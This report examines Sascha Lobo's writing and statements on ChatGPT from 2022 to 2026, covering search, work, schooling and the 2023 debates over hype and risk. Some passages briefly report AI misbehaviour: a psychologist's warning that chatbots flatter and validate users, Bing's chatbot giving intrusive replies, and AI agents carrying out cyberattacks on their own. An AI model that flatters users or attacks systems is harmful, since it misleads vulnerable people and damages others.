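# Sascha Lobo's Spiegel columns on ChatGPT and generative AI, 2022 to 2023

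## The column and Lobo's first judgement of ChatGPT, winter 2022 to 2023

Sascha Lobo is a German author and blogger who has written a regular column for the website of the news magazine Der Spiegel since 2011. In the column, "Mensch-Maschine" ("human-machine"), he writes mainly about the internet and the social effects of new technology. Lobo, a Berliner born in 1975, started out in advertising. He founded a short-lived agency in 2000, stayed in the industry for some years, and helped start the blog Riesenmaschine ("giant machine") in 2005. In 2006 he and Holm Friebe published *Wir nennen es Arbeit* ("We call it work"), a book about digital bohemians who live without a permanent job. In 2007 he co-founded a marketing agency for blogs.

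Lobo built his early career on the internet, but declared in 2014 that it had disappointed him. He also earns money from talks and consulting on digital subjects, which is relevant when weighing his views because the people who book such speakers usually want to hear that a technology matters. In September 2023 he joined the advisory board of IU Internationale Hochschule, a private university. The same year he gave the keynote at a conference of bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation. According to *We need something like the economic miracle in the AI sector*, bidt's interview with him after the speech, he appealed to Europe not to become paralysed over AI. When the interviewer asked which aspects of life AI would improve over the next 10 to 15 years, he said he expected it to have a positive influence on most of them.

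That describes Lobo as a speaker. The only evidence for his columns in ChatGPT's first winter, from December 2022 to February 2023, is a second-hand headline that is probably his. It leaves open which examples he used, what he thought the program could do and where he saw its limits.

### How ChatGPT produces text

The American company OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Albrecht (2023) describes its rapid spread in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, a background paper from the office that advises the German parliament on technology. A million people signed up within five days, and by early February 2023 ChatGPT reportedly had 100 million active users a month. TikTok had needed about nine months to reach that number.

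ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. In the first stage of training, the network processes a huge quantity of writing, which gradually changes its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit what people wrote. Albrecht puts the model at 175 billion parameters and the training material at 300 billion pieces of text. In the second stage, human feedback tunes the model for its task, which for ChatGPT is conversation on any subject.

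When someone types a question, the model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is. After "The capital of Bavaria is", "Munich" should be far more probable than "Nuremberg". The program picks one piece, partly at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Lewandowski (2024) explains in *Die Zukunft der Suchmaschinen*, a lecture on the future of search engines, that this randomness makes the text more natural and varied. Because of the randomness, the same question can also get different answers on different days.

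This procedure does not check the finished sentence against the facts. Suppose a user asks who was mayor of a small village in 1974. The training text may not contain the answer, but it contains thousands of sentences that name a mayor, so a plausible name is a probable continuation. The result is a hallucination, a fluent statement by a language model that is false or invented. The same calculation produces true and false sentences in equally good style, so readers cannot tell from the writing which are false.

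Albrecht considered this a limit built into the system. He argued that users had trouble checking the answers because they were so well written and came without references. He also pointed to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically and act on it. He concluded that people could use such a program responsibly only where they were able to judge the answer themselves or where factual accuracy mattered less.

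StackOverflow, a site where developers answer one another's technical questions, temporarily banned answers written by ChatGPT in the week after the chatbot's release. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* reported at the time that the site was filling up with wrong answers to difficult questions. The answers sounded confident, and the people who posted them had perhaps not checked them.

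### A headline about the end of Google

The headline "Bessere Treffer durch ChatGPT: Das Ende von Google, wie wir es kannten" ("Better hits through ChatGPT: the end of Google as we knew it") is probably Lobo's. It appears, followed by the word "Kolumne", in *Eine unendliche Diskussion (AI generiert)*, a public list of bookmarks about AI. The list gives no author or date, so Lobo's authorship is unconfirmed. A date in December 2022 is also unconfirmed, though the subject would suit the first weeks after ChatGPT's release.

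Another Spiegel column from the period has a web address that translates as "ChatGPT marks the end of irrelevant artificial intelligence". Albrecht lists it among the texts that people published in the chatbot's name that winter, along with speeches in several state parliaments and a Christmas sermon. He names no human author for it, so the column is not evidence of what Lobo thought, though it is easy to mistake for one of his.

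A headline is limited evidence of a columnist's views, since editors at most publications help write it. This one contains two separate claims. The first is that ChatGPT gives better hits than Google. The second, about Google's future, is more cautious than it looks, because "as we knew it" allows for Google to survive in another form. A writer could defend the second claim while conceding that the first was often false.

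The German newsletter Internet-Observatorium took roughly that position in December 2022. Its author, who signs as Johannes, admitted that his first impression was that ChatGPT changes everything. On reflection, he thought the program offered a first glimpse of how people's use of digital technology would change. He pointed out that OpenAI had turned an existing model, GPT-3.5, into a product, so the technology itself was not new. He found the output often a bit dull and the humour too conventional. But he thought that for the first time a chatbot seemed to deliver what the makers of personal assistants had long promised, and that it made a page of Google results look old-fashioned.

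Lobo was just as plain that ChatGPT's answers were often incorrect. He cited the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who described its output as pastiche, an imitation of knowledge. Pessimists were already predicting that machine-written rubbish would fill the web and Google's results, and that later models would learn from it and produce more. Johannes saw no evidence yet for anything so extreme and assumed that GPT-4, the next model, would have better plausibility checks.

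If the Google headline is Lobo's, both men focused on the moment when a person who wants to know something turns to a computer. They would differ on "better hits", because the newsletter credits ChatGPT with a better way of asking but withholds judgement on whether the answers are better. The headline alone doesn't show whether the column also withheld judgement.

### Would chatbots replace web search?

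Others that winter went further than "as we knew it". Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, predicted that chatbots could make ordinary search engines obsolete within two years, as Hearing (2023), in *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines*, reported on 1 February. The case for replacement, whoever makes it, needs roughly four steps:

1. People who type something into a search engine want an answer, and they put up with the list of links because it leads to one.
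2. A chatbot gives the answer directly, in a few paragraphs, and takes follow-up questions.
3. Once those answers are good enough, people stop opening the list.
4. Without visitors the search engine loses its business, and the chatbot takes its place.

The first step holds for many searches, but in many others people want a particular page, such as a bank's login page or a newspaper's own article, and a summary can't replace it.

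Even a sceptic can agree with the second step. Lewandowski, who ultimately rejected the idea of replacement, saw real promise in exploratory searches, where people don't yet know exactly what they are looking for and learn as they go. A conversation suits such searches better than a single query followed by a list of documents.

The first problem is the claim that ChatGPT was "good enough". In December 2022 its data ended in 2021, as Internet-Observatorium noted, so it was no use for news, opening hours or last night's football. It gave no sources, and it was wrong so often that StackOverflow banned it. If users have to check every answer in a search engine anyway, asking the chatbot adds a step.

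Microsoft responded in February 2023 with a new version of its search engine, Bing. Lewandowski explains that the system turns a user's question into one or more search queries and fetches the top results, from which the language model writes a fluent answer. This solves the problem of outdated data and gives the model something to work from besides its training. The answer can still be wrong, because the model may misstate what a page says or summarise a page that is itself wrong. By 19 February, Microsoft had restricted the chatbot after it gave intrusive replies, according to a Der Spiegel article that Albrecht lists.

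Bing's design also shows what is wrong with the fourth step. A chatbot that answers from the current web needs a search engine to crawl the web, index what it finds, and choose the few pages the model will use. The list of links can disappear from the screen, but the search engine still runs, and more depends on it than before because the user no longer sees the other results and can't easily pick a different one. Lewandowski concluded in February 2024 that ChatGPT was no substitute for search engines and that they would still be needed.

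He had doubts about the quality of the source texts. Companies have long produced poor texts just so that search engines will find them, and in 2019 Google detected 25 billion spam documents a day. Language models make such texts cheaper to produce. Meanwhile, some publishers are withholding their content. By November 2023, according to a count that Lewandowski quotes, 252 of 3,000 popular websites had blocked Google from using their content for its AI models. The New York Times was among the publishers that forbade such use. He observed that people who want to sway public opinion, by contrast, want their content to be used, and may even prefer answers that obscure where a claim came from. If he is right, careful sources will tend to drop out of the answers, while those with an agenda remain. This problem is more fundamental than the errors of 2022 because a better language model doesn't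 solve it.

The newsletter Internet-Observatorium cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that each chat cost the company a few cents. OpenAI also had no store of personal data like Google's. The newsletter suggested that this might push ChatGPT towards becoming a tool for professionals. It also asked whether Google could turn its existing technology into a product in time. Google had foreseen the move from searching to asking, the newsletter said, but had used AI mostly behind the scenes, to sort results and target advertisements.

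Buchheit's two years ran out in February 2025 with Google still in place. That November, MacKenzie (2025) wrote in *The Future of Search* that he could still count on Google for a useful link for almost any query, below some advertisements and an "AI Overview", Google's machine-written summary. He put the company's worth at around $3 trillion and called its future far from certain. Meanwhile, according to Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Killing Search and SEO?*, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, four times as many as a year earlier, and AI tools were sending more than 250 million visits a day to websites. People were plainly using these tools for questions they would once have put to Google.

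By 2026, search engines had built AI answers into their results pages, and chatbots had built in results from the web (Lewandowski 2026). ChatGPT now cites web sources, most prominently on current events, which partly addresses the lack of references that Albrecht had criticised. Readers can check these sources, although a link doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. Lewandowski still calls chatbots an extension of search rather than a replacement, one that expands what people can get done in a search. Google itself has moved further towards the chatbot. On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* is a radio discussion of a new Google search bar that returns a synthesised answer where the links used to be. The forecast that Google would be replaced has not come true, but "the end of Google as we knew it" is a fair description of a search page without its list of links.

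## What Lobo expected for work, media and education in 2023

In March 2023 Lobo addressed whether a machine may make decisions that people have so far made themselves. His column "KI kann menschliche Verantwortung nicht ersetzen? – Doch!" ("AI can't replace human responsibility? Yes, it can!") responded to a statement by the German Ethics Council, which advises the federal government and parliament. It is his only traceable column from that year that bears on work. This report relies on a summary of its argument by Maik Riecken, who advises schools in Lower Saxony on media education, in Bildungsportal Niedersachsen's *Wie Sprachmodelle wie ChatGPT unsere Gesellschaft verändern werden*.

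### Compulsory AI in medical diagnosis

According to Riecken, Lobo demanded that AI replace human decisions in certain areas. For the council, that went beyond the final limit. The example is a medical diagnosis, where someone enters laboratory results and the patient's history into a language model trained specially on medical knowledge. The model then identifies illnesses that would fit, and it can draw on more knowledge than any one doctor has. Lobo thought using such a model should be mandatory because it was superior to a human.

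Researchers can test whether the model is "superior" by giving it and doctors the same cases and counting the correct diagnoses. Even if it is, that alone doesn't justify making it "mandatory", a demand that comes with no date or number. A law could require doctors to consult the model but leave the final decision to them, in which case they could overrule a correct diagnosis. It could also let the model's diagnosis override the doctor's, which is closer to the column's title, but then nobody could stop a wrong one. Riecken's summary doesn't specify which rule Lobo had in mind. The only reason it gives is accuracy, although the title is about responsibility, and a more accurate model still can't be held accountable to a patient for its mistakes.

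Riecken found the argument persuasive at first sight but objected that a model is only as good as the data it receives. In a diagnosis, those data come from a conversation between two people, which can go wrong. The same illness can cause completely different symptoms in different patients. He also wondered how a doctor's experience and ability to talk to others would weigh against the machine's information. Part of this objection applies to doctors too, since they also reason from incomplete histories, but a doctor who is unsure can ask the patient another question, while a model that receives a finished form can't.

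### Jobs

Diagnosis is only one of a doctor's tasks, so a hospital that automates it may employ as many doctors as before. In no traceable 2023 column did Lobo name the occupations AI would affect, predict whether jobs would vanish or change, or say when this would happen.

The closest thing to a prediction for 2023 is *Lobo*, an undated teaser on PwC Plus, the subscription service of the auditing firm PwC. In it, Lobo expects AI to transform the economy as the steam engine once did, and he warns that Germany and Europe will lose jobs and prosperity if they regulate it too tightly. The steam engine comparison conveys the size of the change but is little use as a forecast, because steam took decades to spread and destroyed some trades while creating others. The warning is also hard to check, since nobody can count the jobs that a less regulated Europe would have had.

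Lobo was more specific in autumn 2026 on the journalist Paul Ronzheimer's podcast. WinFuture's *Schwache KI-Strategie* (2026) reports that he considered unemployment of up to 30% possible in Germany if the technological transformation fails. Germany last had such a rate in the Depression of the early 1930s. He thinks the risk grows the less the country makes sensible use of AI. He expects well-paid jobs to become rarer, but not layoffs across the board.

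Unemployment of 30% is easier to reconcile with the absence of a general wave of layoffs if German companies lose orders to foreign competitors that use AI better, and then stop hiring, shrink or close one by one. This would fit Lobo's condition, because the jobs would disappear where AI was missing. The forecast is still almost impossible to refute, because "up to" and "possible" cover nearly every outcome and he gave no year. His expectation about well-paid jobs would be easier to test if he had named a level of pay and a date.

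Companies attributed about 5,000 layoffs a month to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, 208,000 in total, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). So far, the count fits Lobo's view that no general wave of layoffs is coming, although it comes from an analysis of the American labour market. Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

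The same count of AI layoffs is poor evidence on the 30%. If a German supplier closed because a better automated rival had taken its customers, it would cite lost orders, so its workers would not be included. The count would also miss jobs that companies decide not to advertise.

Lobo thought the transformation would fail because of investors who want safety above all, and he called Germany the "Nichtschwimmerbecken der Welt", the world's non-swimmers' pool. He claimed that wealthy investors put 97% of their capital into property, a figure that is hard to reconcile with the many large German fortunes that consist of shares in family companies. He didn't blame German science and, according to WinFuture, ranked the country's AI research among the three best in the world in some areas. But he complained that over several decades the country had failed to keep skilled people and persuade them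 to found companies, which partly undid the successes of its research.

He also blamed politics and public attitudes. He said successful founders often meet with rejection in a country whose basic attitude is hostile to business. He considered overregulation, European digital policy and German data protection rules an extra burden on young companies. He complained that legislators sometimes treat regulation as a product in itself and had deliberately obstructed young companies. These causes call for different remedies. A simpler data protection law would save a start-up time and legal fees, but it wouldn't by itself persuade a cautious investor to sell a block of flats and buy a stake in the company.

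Lobo's condition that Germany must use AI *sensibly* also matters more than it seems to. Riecken expected language models to take over much of the country's formulaic writing, such as doctors' reports, care records, minutes and funding applications, with an expert still checking the result. He thought this would help where people had failed to claim money that was available to them, but not where schools compete for special-needs support, because the shortage there is one of staff. Once every school can use AI to produce a well-argued application, the authorities will find another way to restrict access, and no child will get more support.

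Lobo's emphasis has changed less since 2023 than his 2026 figure of 30% unemployment suggests. In spring 2023 he wanted to make AI compulsory where it outperformed people, and in his bidt keynote that year he appealed to Europe not to become paralysed. He saw too little AI as the danger in both 2023 and 2026, but in 2026 he spoke much more about the consequences, including the unemployment it could bring.

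### Journalism and writing as a trade

No 2023 column by Lobo on journalism, publishers or writing for a living has been found, so his expectations for his own trade that year are unknown.

In the article where he discussed Lobo's column, Riecken also made a forecast. He thought news items, sports reports, product descriptions and summaries were exposed to automation, because a model can write them from limited instructions and the data often already exist in digital form. In handball, for example, officials keep a detailed record of each match, which a language model could turn into a match report with hardly any human help. The forecast is precise enough to check because he specified the kind of text, the input and the degree of automation. It covers much of a newspaper's routine output, but not obviously a column like Lobo's, which isn't based on such a record.

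Riecken also expected publishers to lose visitors. He thought the generated answer would fully satisfy a large group of users, who would have no reason to click on the source even if the program named it. German law gives press publishers a right, the Leistungsschutzrecht, over the use of their texts by online services. Riecken foresaw interesting times for that right, because a model that writes a new text for each query no longer needs to quote even short passages.

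### Schools and universities

Lobo's traceable 2023 columns also don't discuss schools, and they make no forecast about homework, exams or lessons in using AI. He had a stake in the subject through his seat on IU's advisory board from September 2023, because private universities benefit when people believe they need new skills. He has also made a podcast, "Zukunft verstehen" ("Understanding the future"), with the technology company Cisco. An undated notice by the media association Eyes & Ears of Europe lists AI's effects on education among the podcast's topics. Neither role shows what he thought schools should do.

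Two scenes in Riecken's article show the problem German teachers faced that spring. Martha, who isn't very good at English, has to write about the three most famous sights in New York. She types the assignment into an app connected to ChatGPT and reads the result aloud in class. Her teacher suspects she has copied it, searches the web, finds nothing and gives her a good mark. Hannes and Fred write their own text, full of mistakes, and paste it into a program that suggests improvements. They accept some changes and reject others that would alter their meaning too much.

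Riecken preferred the boys' method because a model's output is correct only with a certain probability. His deeper argument, about learning, was that the important part of writing is the thinking that goes into the text. A pupil who only instructs a model skips that thinking and has to judge the finished product instead. That takes a great deal of judgement, which pupils are still developing, so it will often overwhelm them. He also expected people who already write well to lose practice.

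Albrecht's paper for the German parliament, published on 21 April 2023, also supports this. Albrecht considered use responsible only if people could judge the answer themselves or if factual accuracy mattered less. Martha meets neither condition, because she can't tell whether the English is good or the facts are right, and her homework is supposed to be correct. Hannes and Fred can at least partly judge the answer, since they know what they wanted to write and can notice when the program changes it. On this reasoning, a general ban on AI in homework would be too broad, and a teacher would do better to ask which part of the work the pupil still has to do.

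Lobo's clearest traceable remarks on schools date from the 2026 podcast. WinFuture reports his complaint that AI has been a compulsory subject in Chinese high schools since 2018, while the German debate is often still about basic questions of media use. He joked that Germans would rather discuss whether children under 27 should be allowed anywhere near a smartphone. A compulsory subject could teach pupils to check what a chatbot gives them, which is the skill Martha lacked, but the fact that China requires the subject doesn't show that its pupils learn this.

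## Lobo between hype and dismissal, and the German replies, from spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. For months afterwards, Germans argued over whether people were overrating or underrating language models. In his one traceable contribution that spring, a column against the German Ethics Council, Lobo objected only to underrating them. He attacked neither inflated promises nor predictions of catastrophe in any traceable column from 2023. The earliest record of his contempt for predictions of catastrophe dates from October 2026.

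The May 2023 Spiegel column "Es rollt ein Tsunami auf uns zu" ("A tsunami is rolling towards us") is probably by Christian Stöcker, another Spiegel columnist. If Lobo did write it, it would make him look like an alarmist himself. The software developer Simon Willison, whose blog the column quotes in translation, linked to it in *8th May 2023* (2023) without naming its author.

### Is a language model a parrot?

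In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine their training text by probability without understanding it. The argument is that a network trained only on text has no experience of fevers or patients. When it writes that someone with a fever should drink plenty of water, it is joining phrases that often occur together, and the reader supplies the meaning.

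The weak point is inferring what a network has learnt from how it learns. A system that has to predict the result of a long sum could memorise thousands of sums, or it could find a procedure that works like addition. The procedure is far more useful for sums that were not in the training text. "It only predicts the next piece of text" therefore describes the task correctly but doesn't explain how the network performs it.

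People who use the phrase also tend to conflate two claims, that the model understands nothing and that it isn't much use. The second doesn't follow from the first, since accountants rely on pocket calculators, which understand nothing either.

In his column, Lobo wanted to make a language model compulsory in medical diagnosis, so he must have thought the technology was useful rather than a toy. His reason was accuracy, but a critic could accept a high average score and still worry about patients whose symptoms fit no common pattern, since a system that only recombined familiar text should do worst with them. Riecken's objection about varying symptoms concerns the same danger, and Lobo made no traceable reply to it.

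Researchers could settle the medical part of this dispute by scoring rare cases separately. If the model's lead over doctors disappeared in those cases, the objection from critics who call it a parrot would matter in practice. If the lead held, the critics might still be right that the model lacks understanding, but a hospital would have no reason not to use it.

The Ethics Council objected on different grounds from the parrot critics. It wanted to limit which decisions people may hand to a machine, a limit that could apply even to a model that never got a diagnosis wrong. Lobo's column is good evidence that he took the technology seriously, but it doesn't show how he would have answered Bender.

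### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI. The signatories wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. Boing Boing's *Tech leaders scientists etc call for pause in AI development* (2023) reproduces the central passage. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories couldn't arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

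The signatories based part of their case on a statement by OpenAI. The company had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. It had also suggested that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The signatories agreed and said that this point had come.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause only in training models more powerful than GPT-4. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have stayed online, and pupils could have kept using them for homework. Even Lobo's compulsory diagnostic model would have been compatible with the pause, provided it was no more powerful than GPT-4.

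No column by Lobo on the letter has been found, so it is unknown whether he supported it. His support seems unlikely, since he urged Europe that year not to become paralysed over AI. But he was talking about Europe's willingness to use and build AI, and the pause proposed in the letter would have affected a few American companies most. A European who feared being left behind might even have welcomed six months to catch up.

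Boing Boing's writer liked the idea of slowing down but thought the laboratories were in an arms race, so verification would need coercive force behind it. A company that stops while a rival secretly carries on loses its lead, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Inspectors would also need to recognise a forbidden system before it was trained, since nobody can measure how powerful a model is until afterwards. They could count the computing power going into it, but better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount.

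This objection is about enforcement and would apply equally if the danger were real, so someone who found the pause unworkable could still have shared the signatories' fears.

### Other German critics that spring

Several German-language writers wrote about the same general debate in 2023. They were not replying to Lobo, but some of their criticism applies to him.

In *Die zermalmende Macht des KI-Konformismus*, a guest commentary in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung, Schneider (2023) marvelled at the "childish admiration" for ChatGPT in Germany, especially among journalists. He called the program a Trojan bomb that would devastate culture and science.

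In June, the political monthly Blätter (2023) described how newspapers' arts pages were outdoing one another with historical comparisons, from the printing press and electricity to the mastery of fire. Lobo's comparison of AI with the steam engine, in the undated PwC teaser, is similar. The Blätter essay also granted that there was reason for enthusiasm, since the programs wrote articles in seconds that readers could hardly tell from human work.

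In *Die Angst vor dem stochastischen Papagei*, published in the left-wing weekly Jungle World, Lang (2023) thought people overrated the technology and that their fear of an all-powerful AI came largely from an urge to see human qualities in computer programs. She still wanted regulation. As her position shows, people can have a reason to call for rules without believing in superhuman machines, because a badly understood program can do harm without being intelligent.

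Marcel Weiß, who writes about the digital economy, took the title of *Stochastischer Papagei, unscharfes JPEG, Autovervollständigung auf Steroiden* (2023) from three popular put-downs of language models ("stochastic parrot, blurry JPEG, autocomplete on steroids"). He complained that rival camps were using the models to confirm what they already believed and to win attention, while the models' usefulness had exploded within six months. Of these writers, he comes closest to Lobo's diagnosis column, in which a model's practical value matters more than the right name for it.

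### Lobo on "Markus Lanz", 2025 and 2026

Two appearances on "Markus Lanz", a talk show on the public broadcaster ZDF, give some idea of whether Lobo's attitude lasted. On 16 December 2025 the subject was people who confide in chatbots instead of friends. Lanz was sceptical and Lobo stressed the opportunities, according to a kreiszeitung.de summary in Ground News' *What Does This Mean, of Course?!* (2025), a collection of press reports on the programme. According to another summary there, Lobo also demonstrated the potential dangers of such conversations, so he may have been less one-sided than the first suggests.

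He made his case by talking to ChatGPT live on air. Particle.news' *Live TV Chatbot Demo Puts Youth Safety and AI Regulation in Sharp Focus*, an undated summary of what is probably the same show, reports that the conversation included playful flirting, which visibly alarmed Lanz. The ethics scholar Judith Simon objected that a chatbot companion simulates friendship and could erode real relationships. The psychologist Leon Windscheid warned that people were using chatbots in place of therapy, although the programs tend to validate users rather than challenge them.

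A live demonstration is a good answer to anyone who still thinks a chatbot is a clumsy toy, but it doesn't address Simon's worry about what happens to a lonely person after months of such conversations. The flirting, if anything, supports Windscheid, because the program was doing what the talk-show guest wanted. In 2023, Lang blamed exaggerated fears on the habit of seeing a person in the program. That habit also helps to make the program attractive as a friend.

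A less substantial reply came from a commentator quoted by Ground News, who mocked Lobo's hair, called him a pseudo-punk and was glad not to have seen him for a long time. The commentator also accused him of trying to lift the discussion to a "meta level" and failing spectacularly.

Lobo returned to *Markus Lanz* on 20 October 2026 to discuss AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and uses for robots, according to ZDF's *Markus Lanz vom 20. Oktober 2026* (2026). Warnings of existential danger had been multiplying since AI systems had carried out such attacks, and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had joined in that September, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Gates* (2026) reported. Gates told the American network NBC that AI could trigger events in which up to a billion people die. Lobo said he'd had trouble suppressing his gag reflex when he heard this, according to Ewald's (2026) review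 for the Berliner Morgenpost, *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat rufen*. The statement angered Lanz too.

According to Ewald's headline, the show's "digital expert" explained why the AI giants are now calling for Trump. That explanation could be part of an argument, though disgust is not one. But a company can profit from a true warning, so its motives don't settle how dangerous the technology is. Ewald herself concluded from the evening that the question of control was legitimate.

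Lobo's "up to 30%" for German unemployment is as hard to refute as Gates's "up to a billion", so if Gates's vagueness disgusted Lobo, his own forecast has the same fault.

He could object to the content instead, but then he would have more to explain. He expects AI to transform the economy, and a technology that powerful should also help people attack a power grid or a hospital's computers. To welcome the economic change and dismiss the danger, he would need a reason to think the damage will stay limited, for example that defenders will gain at least as much from AI as attackers.
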